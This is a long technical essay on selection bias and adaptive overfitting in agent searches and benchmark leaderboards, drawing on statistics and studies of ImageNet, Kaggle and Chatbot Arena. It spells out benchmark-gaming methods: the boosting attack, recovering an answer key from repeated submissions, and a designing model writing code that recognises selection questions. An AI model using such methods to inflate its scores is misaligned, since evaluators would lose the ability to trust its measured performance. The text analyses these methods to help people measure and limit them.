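With complementary labels, the noise in an agent's score depends on its accuracy, even if every candidate has the same number of labels. On 88 questions, the standard error is 13.8 points for an agent with 25% accuracy and 10.3 points for one with 65%. Bad agents therefore get somewhat noisier scores than good ones, which raises their chance of coming first by luck.

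*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within 1 point of the average get unbiased scores with normal errors of standard deviation 2, while all other candidates get perfectly accurate scores. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average quality of the selected candidates eventually falls back to the pool average, because a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error than from an exceptional one. If every candidate's score had the larger error, average quality would keep rising with the threshold. More accurate scores for the best candidates make selection worse because those candidates no longer get lucky boosts.

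### Errors with heavy tails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one version, regressional Goodhart, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. This is fairly harmless in the normal model, because the real lead grows with the measured lead.

The winner's quality and the inflation in its score depend on how quickly large errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gives the example of a normal distribution, where a draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has under a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. When quality and error are both normal, an extreme value of either is so unlikely that a very high score usually comes from a moderate amount of each. With heavy-tailed distributions, extreme values are much more common, and a very high score is usually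 due almost entirely to one of the two.

Kwa and colleagues prove a result for each case, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the errors have a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches the pool average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these candidates grows without limit.

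Suppose the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size. If a candidate scores far above average, by L points, its expected real lead is roughly 4s²/L, where s is the true spread. With a true spread of 5 points, the expected real lead is about 2.5 points for a measured lead of 40, and only about 1.25 for a measured lead of 80. In the normal model, doubling the measured lead would double the expected real lead.

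The number of candidates also matters more when the errors have heavy tails. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives another upper limit on the average of the highest draw, (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations. Unlike √(2 ln N), this limit holds for independent draws from any single distribution with a finite standard deviation. It allows an average inflation of up to 3.8 standard errors for 30 candidates and 22 for 1,000, compared with 2.04 and 3.24 for equally good candidates with normal errors.

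The sampling error in an accuracy score is not heavy-tailed, because the average of 88 right-or-wrong marks is roughly normal and can't exceed 100%. Heavy tails are more plausible for open-ended ratings, for instance if a judge model gives absurdly high marks to a few strange outputs. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a chatbot's reply. One model's ratings of 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, but its ratings of random token strings were harder to classify. These results are weak evidence about the much larger judge models of 2026.

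The assumption that error is independent of quality is more doubtful. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent. A reader of the original blog post similarly objected that experts who judge ordinary research proposals well may still fail completely on one designed to manipulate them, which doesn't look like random noise.

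Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since the theorem only says that the selected candidates are no better than average. The reply was that independent errors can't make the outcome any worse than that. Errors that depend on quality can. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied normal errors that have a covariance c with quality. At high scores, the real share of the lead becomes

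(s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c),

which equals the reliability if c is zero. They prove that selection still raises quality if quality varies more than error does. In the complementary-label example, the error variance is six times the variance in quality, so this guarantee does not apply. If quality and error had a correlation below about −0.4, the top scorer would on average be worse than a random candidate. Fortunately, an unbiased score rules this out, because its error averages zero at every level of quality and so c is zero. The danger is real for a judge that overrates bad agents and underrates good ones.

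An unbiased score offers less protection when tails are heavy. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors, and selecting harder drives quality down to its minimum. The errors in that example are biased, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, and selecting harder still lowers quality without limit.

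Hu and Tang found that the normal formula overstates reliability when a few rewrites have extremely low true quality. Suppose three of the 30 candidates are broken and score 40 points below the rest. The spread rises from 5 points to 13, and the formula's estimate of reliability for complementary labels rises from 0.14 to 0.52. But the winner will almost certainly be one of the 27 working candidates, and among those the reliability is still 0.14. It makes sense to set obvious failures aside before estimating the spread.

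### More candidates or more labels?

Free-form answers need separate expert ratings for each candidate, so testing more candidates leaves fewer ratings for each. The table covers different numbers of candidates, with a budget of 2,640 ratings split equally among them, a true spread of 5 points and independent errors. The accurate ratings are as noisy as full labels in the earlier example, and the noisy ones are as noisy as complementary labels.

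| Candidates | Ratings each | Real lead (accurate) | Inflation (accurate) | Real lead (noisy) | Inflation (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 660 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 264 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 132 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 17.0 |
| 30 | 88 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 23.5 |
| 60 | 44 | 6.4 | 14.5 | 3.2 | 39.1 |

With accurate ratings, the best number of candidates is a little over 20, and with noisy ratings it is about 10. Near the best number, adding candidates changes the real lead little but keeps increasing inflation. Going from 10 candidates to 30 with accurate ratings improves the winner by less than half a point and triples its inflation. If the winner's score needs to be roughly right, it is better to err toward fewer candidates.

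On multiple-choice questions, where all candidates can share the same labels, adding a candidate takes only the model calls to run it, and in the normal model it always makes the winner slightly better on average. But better labels usually help more. With complementary labels on 88 questions, going from 30 candidates to 100 raises the real lead from 3.8 points to 4.7. Full labels on the same questions raise it to 7.0 with the original 30 candidates. Matching that with complementary labels would take about 6,500 candidates, even if the normal model were still accurate that far into the tail. More varied candidates would also help. Under complementary labels, doubling the true spread from 5 to 10 points more than triples the real lead, from 3.8 to 12.8.

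Splitting the ratings equally wastes many of them on candidates that are clearly not the best. Successive halving avoids this by giving every candidate a few ratings, dropping the worse half, giving the rest more ratings, and repeating until one is left. Racing is similar but has no fixed rounds. It drops a candidate as soon as chance is unlikely to explain how far its score is behind the leader's.

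Even one round of cuts helps. Suppose we give 40 candidates 33 accurate ratings each, keep the top 10 and give each of those another 132. This also takes 2,640 ratings, but the finalists have 165 each, and the winner's real lead is about 8.2 points instead of the 7.1 from the best equal split. With noisy ratings, the gain is smaller, about 4.9 points instead of 4.4, because the early cut eliminates more of the good candidates.

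Several systems use versions of this idea. According to Hu and Tang, the prompt optimiser GEPA tests each proposal on a small batch of tasks before running it on the full selection set. DGM and HGM, which modify agents' own code, evaluate candidates on progressively larger sets of tasks. ProTeGi and TRIPLE, two other prompt optimisers, treat selection as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly decides which candidate to test next based on the results so far.

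These methods deliberately give some candidates fewer ratings than others, so the final choice should be limited to candidates that reached the last round. A candidate dropped after 33 ratings may have a higher average than any finalist ends up with, because the finalists' early luck tends to fade as more ratings come in.

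## What changes when the search learns from earlier scores?

The estimates of inflation so far hold for a pool of candidates written before any scoring, but most agent searches are adaptive. In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, for example, earlier scores influence which candidates come next. If the scores partly reflect real quality, later candidates will tend to be better than earlier ones. But the scores also partly reflect chance results on one selection set, and the search can learn from those too.

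### The guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

Suppose k candidates exist before anyone draws the n selection questions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of each score. If we average n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the probability of missing the true mean by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound extends this to all the candidates at once, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two. The probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

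2k exp(−2nε²).

If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

of the candidate's true quality. The winner is one of the k candidates, so the guarantee covers its score as well. The candidates can all answer the same questions, since the union bound does not require their errors to be independent.

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 4.3 points for one candidate, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. For k candidates and n questions, the error is of order √(log k/n), so even a huge pool adds limited error. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method of estimating the best candidate's quality can improve on this rate in general.

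### Where the guarantee fails

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a candidate that does not depend on the selection questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) defines the adaptive setting as one where each candidate is a function of the earlier candidates and their scores. Those scores depend on the questions, so the new candidate does too.

Repairing the argument requires counting every candidate the search might have proposed if the scores had come out differently. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates and then builds one more by deciding, for each of the 100, whether to copy its answers or reverse them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to make these decisions, so we replace k with 2ᵏ in the bound, which then grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). With 1,000 questions, the 95% bound rises from 6.4 points to 19.

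*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this kind of counting to adaptive analyses in general. A score on n questions has n + 1 possible values, so k scores can form at most (n + 1)ᵏ histories. The worst error any search can produce is therefore of order √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

Blum and Hardt found a very simple search whose error reaches √(k/n). We need such an example because a looser bound doesn't prove that the error is larger.

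### The boosting attack

Suppose a selection set has n yes-or-no questions, and we can submit lists of answers and see their scores. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit k lists in which every answer is a coin toss.
2. Read the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%. Blum and Hardt discard the others, but it works better to invert them, changing every yes to no and every no to yes, so that a list with 48% right becomes one with 52% right.
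4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the resulting lists give.

With 1,000 questions, the score of a random list has a standard error of 1.58 points. Ordinary selection from a fixed pool of 100 such lists will produce a best score of about 54%, because the highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard errors above the mean.

The vote does much better. After the inversions, every list scores at least 50%, and the average is 51.26%, because normally distributed errors average 0.80 standard errors in size. On any one question, the right answer gets an average of 51.26 votes out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split, so the right answer wins the vote about 60% of the time. If we discard the low scorers instead of inverting them, the vote scores about 57%.

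Neither the best list nor the vote has any real skill, and both would be right 50% of the time on new questions. The vote's inflation is therefore 10 points, well above the 6.4-point bound for 100 fixed candidates. The right answer's lead in the vote grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only as √k. Each list's contribution to that lead is proportional to 1/√n, so for k well below n, the inflation is roughly √(k/n)/π.

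| Submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | True quality of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt ran the version that discards low scorers against a simulated leaderboard modelled on that of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The leaderboard used 4,000 random labels, and another 8,000 served as an independent check. The leaderboard score was strongly biased, while accuracy on the other labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding scores to five decimal places does not prevent this bias, because their theorem holds as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

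The attack adapts only once, in the final submission, because the random lists don't depend on any score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) stress in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that one such step is enough. With a number of exact averages proportional to n, an analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset and then ask a question on which the dataset is badly unrepresentative. For example, if the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who changes one answer at a time and watches whether the score rises or falls can recover the whole answer key in n + 1 submissions.

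*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) attacked four language model benchmarks in a similar way. The candidates were random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two language models, and the final router took a majority vote of earlier ones. The attacker could make 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. When the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, the gap between scores on reused and held-out questions was 4.1 points (the 90th percentile over trials, averaged over the benchmarks). When it revealed the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission dominated, the gap was 8.4 points. In 95% of those trials, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones, compared with 49% under the more limited feedback.

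They also prove that the number of questions needed to track the best score under every weighting of the tasks can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, so information about the selection set can leak in many more ways. This is worrying for agent searches because the designing model often receives much more than a single total score. But the experiments show only what a deliberate attack can do, not how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

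### How many adaptive scores can any method get right?

The boosting attack relies on exact or nearly exact scores. An organiser could add random noise to each score before releasing it. Dwork and colleagues show that this can keep about n² adaptively chosen estimates accurate, compared with about n for plain averages. Two further papers prove that it is hard to do much better.

The problem can be studied as a game between an analyst and a method that holds n data points from an unknown population. The analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some property, and the method must answer accurately. An agent's accuracy is one such share. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the method can use plain averages of its data to answer a number of questions that is nearly exponential in n.

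Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, construct an analyst that can get a wrong answer from every computationally efficient method with about n³ adaptive questions. The analyst works in rounds of roughly n² questions. In each round, it identifies one of the data points from the method's answers by using a fingerprinting code, a technique originally developed to trace pirated copies. It then leaves that point out of later questions so that the next round exposes another. Once only a few points remain hidden, the analyst can easily find a question that the method will answer wrongly.

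Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the number of questions from n³ to n², which essentially matches what noisy answers can achieve. Their result rests on several assumptions:

- The analyst is actively trying to make the method fail, and knows the population from which the data came.
- The method has to work for every possible population.
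- Each data point has many attributes, so that the number of possible data points is far larger than any fixed power of n.
- The method has limited computing power, and one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. If the data have about n² attributes, the result holds without either of these conditions.

An analyst who already knows the population has little reason to ask about it, so *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) considers one who doesn't. It still proves hardness results, but under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. The requirement that a method handle every population may matter more. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) points out that the existing hardness results depend on this requirement, so they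 don't rule out efficient methods that do better on particular kinds of data.

Randomness is essential against the strongest analysts. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic method with about n questions, up to a logarithmic factor. This includes any fixed rule for rounding or withholding scores. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can still answer about n² questions under standard cryptographic assumptions.

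All these results describe how the limits grow with n but omit constant factors, so they don't give a safe number of candidates for 88 questions. A search with 30 candidates is also well below both n and n², and the lower bounds don't imply that anything must go wrong in that range.

### How much information does the choice use?

Counting candidates is a crude way to measure how far a choice depends on luck. A search might have a million possible outcomes and nearly always return the same one. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure the dependence directly. They use the mutual information I between the choice and the measured scores, which is the amount by which knowing the choice reduces our uncertainty about the scores. If every score has noise scale σ, the average inflation is at most

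σ√(2I).

For normal errors, σ is the standard error. Information here is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. The proof has three main steps:

1. Consider only the selection sets on which a particular candidate wins, and call its average error on those sets Δ.
2. If a candidate's errors have noise scale σ, their average can shift from zero to Δ only if their distribution changes by at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats (the measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
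3. Averaged over the possible winners, these changes add up to at most I. The average of Δ² is therefore at most 2σ²I, and the average of Δ is at most the square root of that.

For a fixed pool of 30 candidates, the choice carries at most ln 30 = 3.4 nats of information about the scores. The bound is √(2 × 3.4) = 2.6 standard errors, the same limit as before. The actual average for equally good candidates is 2.04. If one candidate were good enough to win on 90% of selection sets, and the other 29 shared the remaining 10% equally, the choice would carry only 0.66 nats and the bound would fall to 1.15. Real differences in quality make the winner more predictable, so luck can inflate its score less.

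An agent search can return almost any program, so there may be no fixed list of candidates to count. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extends the bound to infinite sets of candidates by using the information that the returned candidate carries about the selection set itself.

In an adaptive search, the information from successive scores adds up. For an agent with 45% accuracy on 88 fully labelled questions, one exact score carries about 3.0 nats. Thirty scores could carry 89 nats, which raises the bound from 2.6 standard errors to 13, or about 71 points. The information can grow in proportion to k, so the bound grows as √k, as it does in the boosting attack.

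The figure of 89 nats assumes the search makes full use of every score. A search that ignores the scores until its final pick uses at most 3.4 of those nats. Some uses of information also cause no bias. Russo and Zou give an example in which the analyst uses one measurement to decide which of the others to report. The choice can carry a lot of information about the first measurement, but if the errors are independent, the reported measurement is unbiased.

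### Weak labels make the bounds too wide to use

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers being averaged. With full labels, each question contributes 0 or 1 to the score. With the complementary labels of Yin and colleagues, a question with K options contributes either 1 or −(K − 2). The range is K − 1 instead of 1, so the bound is K − 1 times as wide.

For 30 fixed candidates on 88 four-option questions, the 95% bound is 20 points with full labels and 60 points with one complementary label per question. The winner in the earlier example with these numbers scored 72% on average, so the 60-point bound would guarantee only that its true accuracy is at least 12%, which is worse than random guessing. Narrowing the bound to 10 points would take about 3,190 questions with complementary labels, compared with 355 with full labels.

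As with a single candidate, the normal approximation is tighter, at about 39 points for all 30 candidates. The information bound is also loose if we know only the range. The noise scale is then half the range divided by √n, or 16 points, so the bound allows an average inflation of up to 42 points, compared with about 25 for equally good candidates.

Weak labels also make the boosting attack more damaging. Suppose we submit 30 lists of random answers to these 88 four-option questions. For each question, we then pick the option with the most votes from high-scoring lists minus votes from low-scoring lists. With full labels, the best single list would score about 34% and the voted answers about 40%. With complementary labels, they would score about 53% and 60%. The true accuracy is 25% in every case.

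### What this implies for a language model that proposes candidates

The upper bounds hold for any method of proposing candidates, including a language model, but they are too loose to be informative at the sizes typical of agent search. The attacks and lower bounds prove that some analysts can do great damage, but not that a language model trying to build a good agent will behave like one of them.

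In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) improved the worst-case error bound for a method that adds normally distributed noise to its answers. On 5,000 data points, the bound was within a factor of 2.5 of the error that a deliberate attack achieved, so better mathematics could tighten it only a little. But they expect the bounds to be extremely pessimistic for ordinary analysts, who, unlike an attacker, aren't looking for questions that overfit.

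An agent search usually has less control than the boosting attack requires. The attack sets the answer to each question separately, whereas rewriting a prompt or workflow changes many answers at once, in ways the designing model can't fully predict. This protection weakens if the designing model can read the selection questions and their expected answers, as it can in AFlow's logs. It could then write instructions that fit those questions, or even code that recognises them.

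Ordinary hill climbing can also add up lucky score gains without any intent to cheat. Suppose a search has 100 selection questions and tries 20 useless edits in sequence. Each edit changes the result on a different set of five questions, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or cause one. If the search keeps every edit that raises the score, it will keep about half of them, and the score will rise by about 19 points in total with no true improvement. If it had tested the 20 edits separately and kept only the best one, the apparent gain would have been about 4 points.

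The luck builds up because each new version inherits the lucky answers of the one before, and testing it again on the same questions doesn't expose them. Real searches are probably less extreme than this example because some edits do help, different edits affect the same questions, and randomness in the model's replies makes part of a lucky score disappear on the next run.

The two growth rates suggest a way to tell whether a search is overfitting through adaptation. In a fixed pool of equally good candidates, going from 30 candidates to 100 raises inflation by about a quarter. If inflation grows as √k, the same increase raises it by more than 80%. Scoring the current leader on held-out questions at several points in the search, without showing those scores to the designing model, would help distinguish the two patterns.

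## What have long-reused benchmarks and public leaderboards shown?

The reuse of machine learning benchmarks is much like an adaptive search. Researchers publish a test set, and for years people compare their models' scores on it and base the next model on whatever did well. In theory, this could cause severe overfitting, but studies of image benchmarks and competitions have mostly found mild overfitting. Those test sets were far larger than the 20 to 128 questions that Hu and colleagues used in their agent search.

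Luck in ranking a fixed set of entries can inflate the top score, and so can learning from the scores of earlier entries. Many studies measure only the combined effect.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), two of the most heavily used benchmarks of the 2010s. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then ran existing models on both the old and the new images.

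On newly collected test images, models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is only about one point. But the rankings mostly held. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third, the fourth rose to first, and the much older AlexNet stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If years of reuse had caused the fall in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the most tuning on the old images.

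This doesn't mean that newer models coped better with the change, because a model near 100% accuracy has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues found a better fit on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table all lose between 0.42 and 0.47 units, with no clear trend from the weakest to the strongest. The lack of a trend is still evidence against overfitting that grew over the years, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a roughly equal loss from reuse across all models.

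### Reuse or harder images?

Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably harder. To test how much image selection matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of candidate images. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed its labeled class.

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
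|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% selection frequency | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but it was not.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was biased, for much the same reason that a search winner's score is. Only about ten annotators had seen each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The original images had already passed a quality filter, whereas the new candidates came from a pool with many poor images. A new image with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have got it by luck than an original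 image with the same frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look two-headed, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

When 40 annotators looked at each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the matched one. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias and explained all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy. The rest might come from overfitting or other differences between the images. From the two studies together, I think reuse inflated ImageNet models' original scores by a few points at most, unless some other difference made the new images easier and hid part of the effect.

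### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions randomly split a single test set into public and private parts, which avoids the problem of matching old and new data. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set but see only their public score during the competition. The private score determines the final ranking after it closes. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

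Roelofs and colleagues studied the 34 competitions scored by accuracy in the most detail. In almost all of them, submissions that improved on the public part improved about equally on the private part. The average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. That average covers every submission, including many that nobody would have picked, so it could hide overfitting among the leaders. They therefore looked separately at the top 10% by public score. The results there were more mixed, but the gaps were still typically under about a point.

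In one competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, the leading submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the private part. Participants had made 24,532 submissions, and the public part had 59,657 examples. Selecting the top scores from that many submissions could produce a gap of about this size by chance alone. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, the 95% bound on chance inflation of the public scores, from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, would be 1.1 points. If the questions had been yes-or-no, a boosting attack with that many submissions could have inflated the score by almost 20 points, far more than the observed gap.

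Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from mild overfitting. But the model of chance was crude because it ignored the similarity between submissions. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, it could also flag tiny gaps.

Large changes in rank between the public and private leaderboards are weaker evidence of overfitting than they might seem, because a small random difference can move a team by many places when many teams have nearly equal scores.

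Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues treated them as outliers. One had a split that was not properly random. The others had very small test sets, in effect, such as a public part with 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. Excluding the small competitions makes sense for a study of Kaggle, but an agent search on 88 questions has more in common with them than with the large ones. (Even in the outliers, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, so they aren't clear cases of overfitting either.)

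Kaggle participants also saw only one number per submission. Allouah and Duchi describe attacks that use richer feedback, and they cite these attacks as a reason to re-examine the expectation that reusing benchmarks is safe.

### Separating luck from learning in hyperparameter search

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone has to choose before training a model. Automated hyperparameter searches resemble agent searches more closely than Kaggle competitions do, because a program proposes each candidate and scores it on a validation set. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) used such searches to measure the two effects separately in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

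The researchers compared random search, which ignores all earlier scores, with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier scores and uses it to choose what to try next. They ran each method 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 configurations per run. For datasets with over 3,000 examples, they used 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing. They split smaller datasets into 40% for training, 20% for validation and 40% for testing.

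To isolate learning from feedback, they recorded how much each configuration's validation result overstated its test result, then averaged this overstatement over the 100 runs at each step. The averages include every configuration, whether or not the search chose it, so picking the luckiest one can't inflate them. Under random search, the averages should stay near zero. If they rise during Bayesian optimisation, the later proposals fit the validation set better than they fit new data.

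The averages rose significantly on 41 of the 48 classification datasets (25 of 29 with two classes and 16 of 19 with more), but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. These counts don't measure the size of the effect, because with 25,000 proposals per dataset, even a slight trend can be statistically significant.

The size of the overfitting is clearest on adult, a dataset with two classes. By the end of the search, the average new proposal was overfitted by about 0.8 points and the selected configuration by 2.2 points, so learning from feedback contributed perhaps a third of the inflation and ranking luck the rest. Together, the two effects inflated the selected configuration's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across all the two-class datasets and 2.9 points across datasets with more classes. The median was 2.3 points in both groups.

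Ten-fold cross-validation, which rotates the validation role among ten parts of the data, reduced the total overstatement on the adult dataset from 2.2 points to 1.3. The average overstatement still rose during the search on all four datasets where the researchers tried cross-validation, so it did not eliminate learning from feedback.

The balance between ranking luck and learning depended on the size of the validation set. With 100 validation examples, the configurations selected by Bayesian optimisation were only 1.1 times as overfitted as those from random search. With 5,000 examples, they were 3.3 times as overfitted, because ranking luck shrank faster than the effect of learning. If agent searches behave similarly, ranking luck probably causes most of the inflation on selection sets of around 100 questions. Bayesian optimisation still found better configurations than random search, so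 using the feedback was worthwhile despite the extra overfitting.

Some searches show no noticeable problem. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 evaluations, with only small gaps between them.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured what happens when researchers break the textbook rule and choose settings by test score. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 random configurations, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. They call the difference "adaptive overfitting", but because the configurations were random, it came only from luck in the ranking.

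On the image benchmarks, choosing by test score made no difference in 41% to 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it made no difference in only 13% of runs. Choosing by test score produced a real average gain on every benchmark, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

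Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, since the rankings of models barely changed. That seems right for rankings but is less reassuring for the scores themselves, because the inflation from choosing the top score is always upward, so it doesn't average out over many runs as variation between runs does.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

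The studies so far assume that we know which candidates competed, but some may be missing from a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using a statistical method similar to chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

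Singh and colleagues found that some providers had tested many private variants before publishing one. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10. They argue that a provider that can test N variants and publish only the best will get an inflated score.

Their simulation produced large gains, but the paper describes them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In a small real experiment, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

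In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gains depend entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points. LMArena also points out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, and that any provider may test private variants if there is capacity.

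The objection remains despite the overlap. The two entries were the same model, so the 17-point gap could only be noise, and a provider that published just the higher score would benefit from it. The reported intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which would require several times as many votes per variant. Much of the disagreement about luck therefore depends on how many votes each variant receives before the provider chooses.

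In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operators also object that the variants may really differ in quality, and that helping a provider find its best one is part of a benchmark's job. A simulation that reports only the highest score can't separate a real lead from inflation. But a provider with 27 attempts still has an advantage over one with a single attempt, and the public can't tell how much of the winner's lead is real if the other 26 scores stay hidden. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the operators for skipping this point in an earlier reply, where they stressed that they publish only the score of the model a provider releases.

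Votes collected after a model is selected reduce the inflation in its score. If the score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then collects another 3,000, the inflation falls to about 5.5 points, assuming the early votes still count. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would keep every score public and limit each provider to testing perhaps three variants at a time.

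Providers can also train models on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even if it does, this kind of learning differs from that in hyperparameter search, because the Arena keeps receiving new prompts. A model that does better on them has improved at satisfying Arena users, though perhaps not at anything else.

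### Estimating inflation from the leaderboard itself

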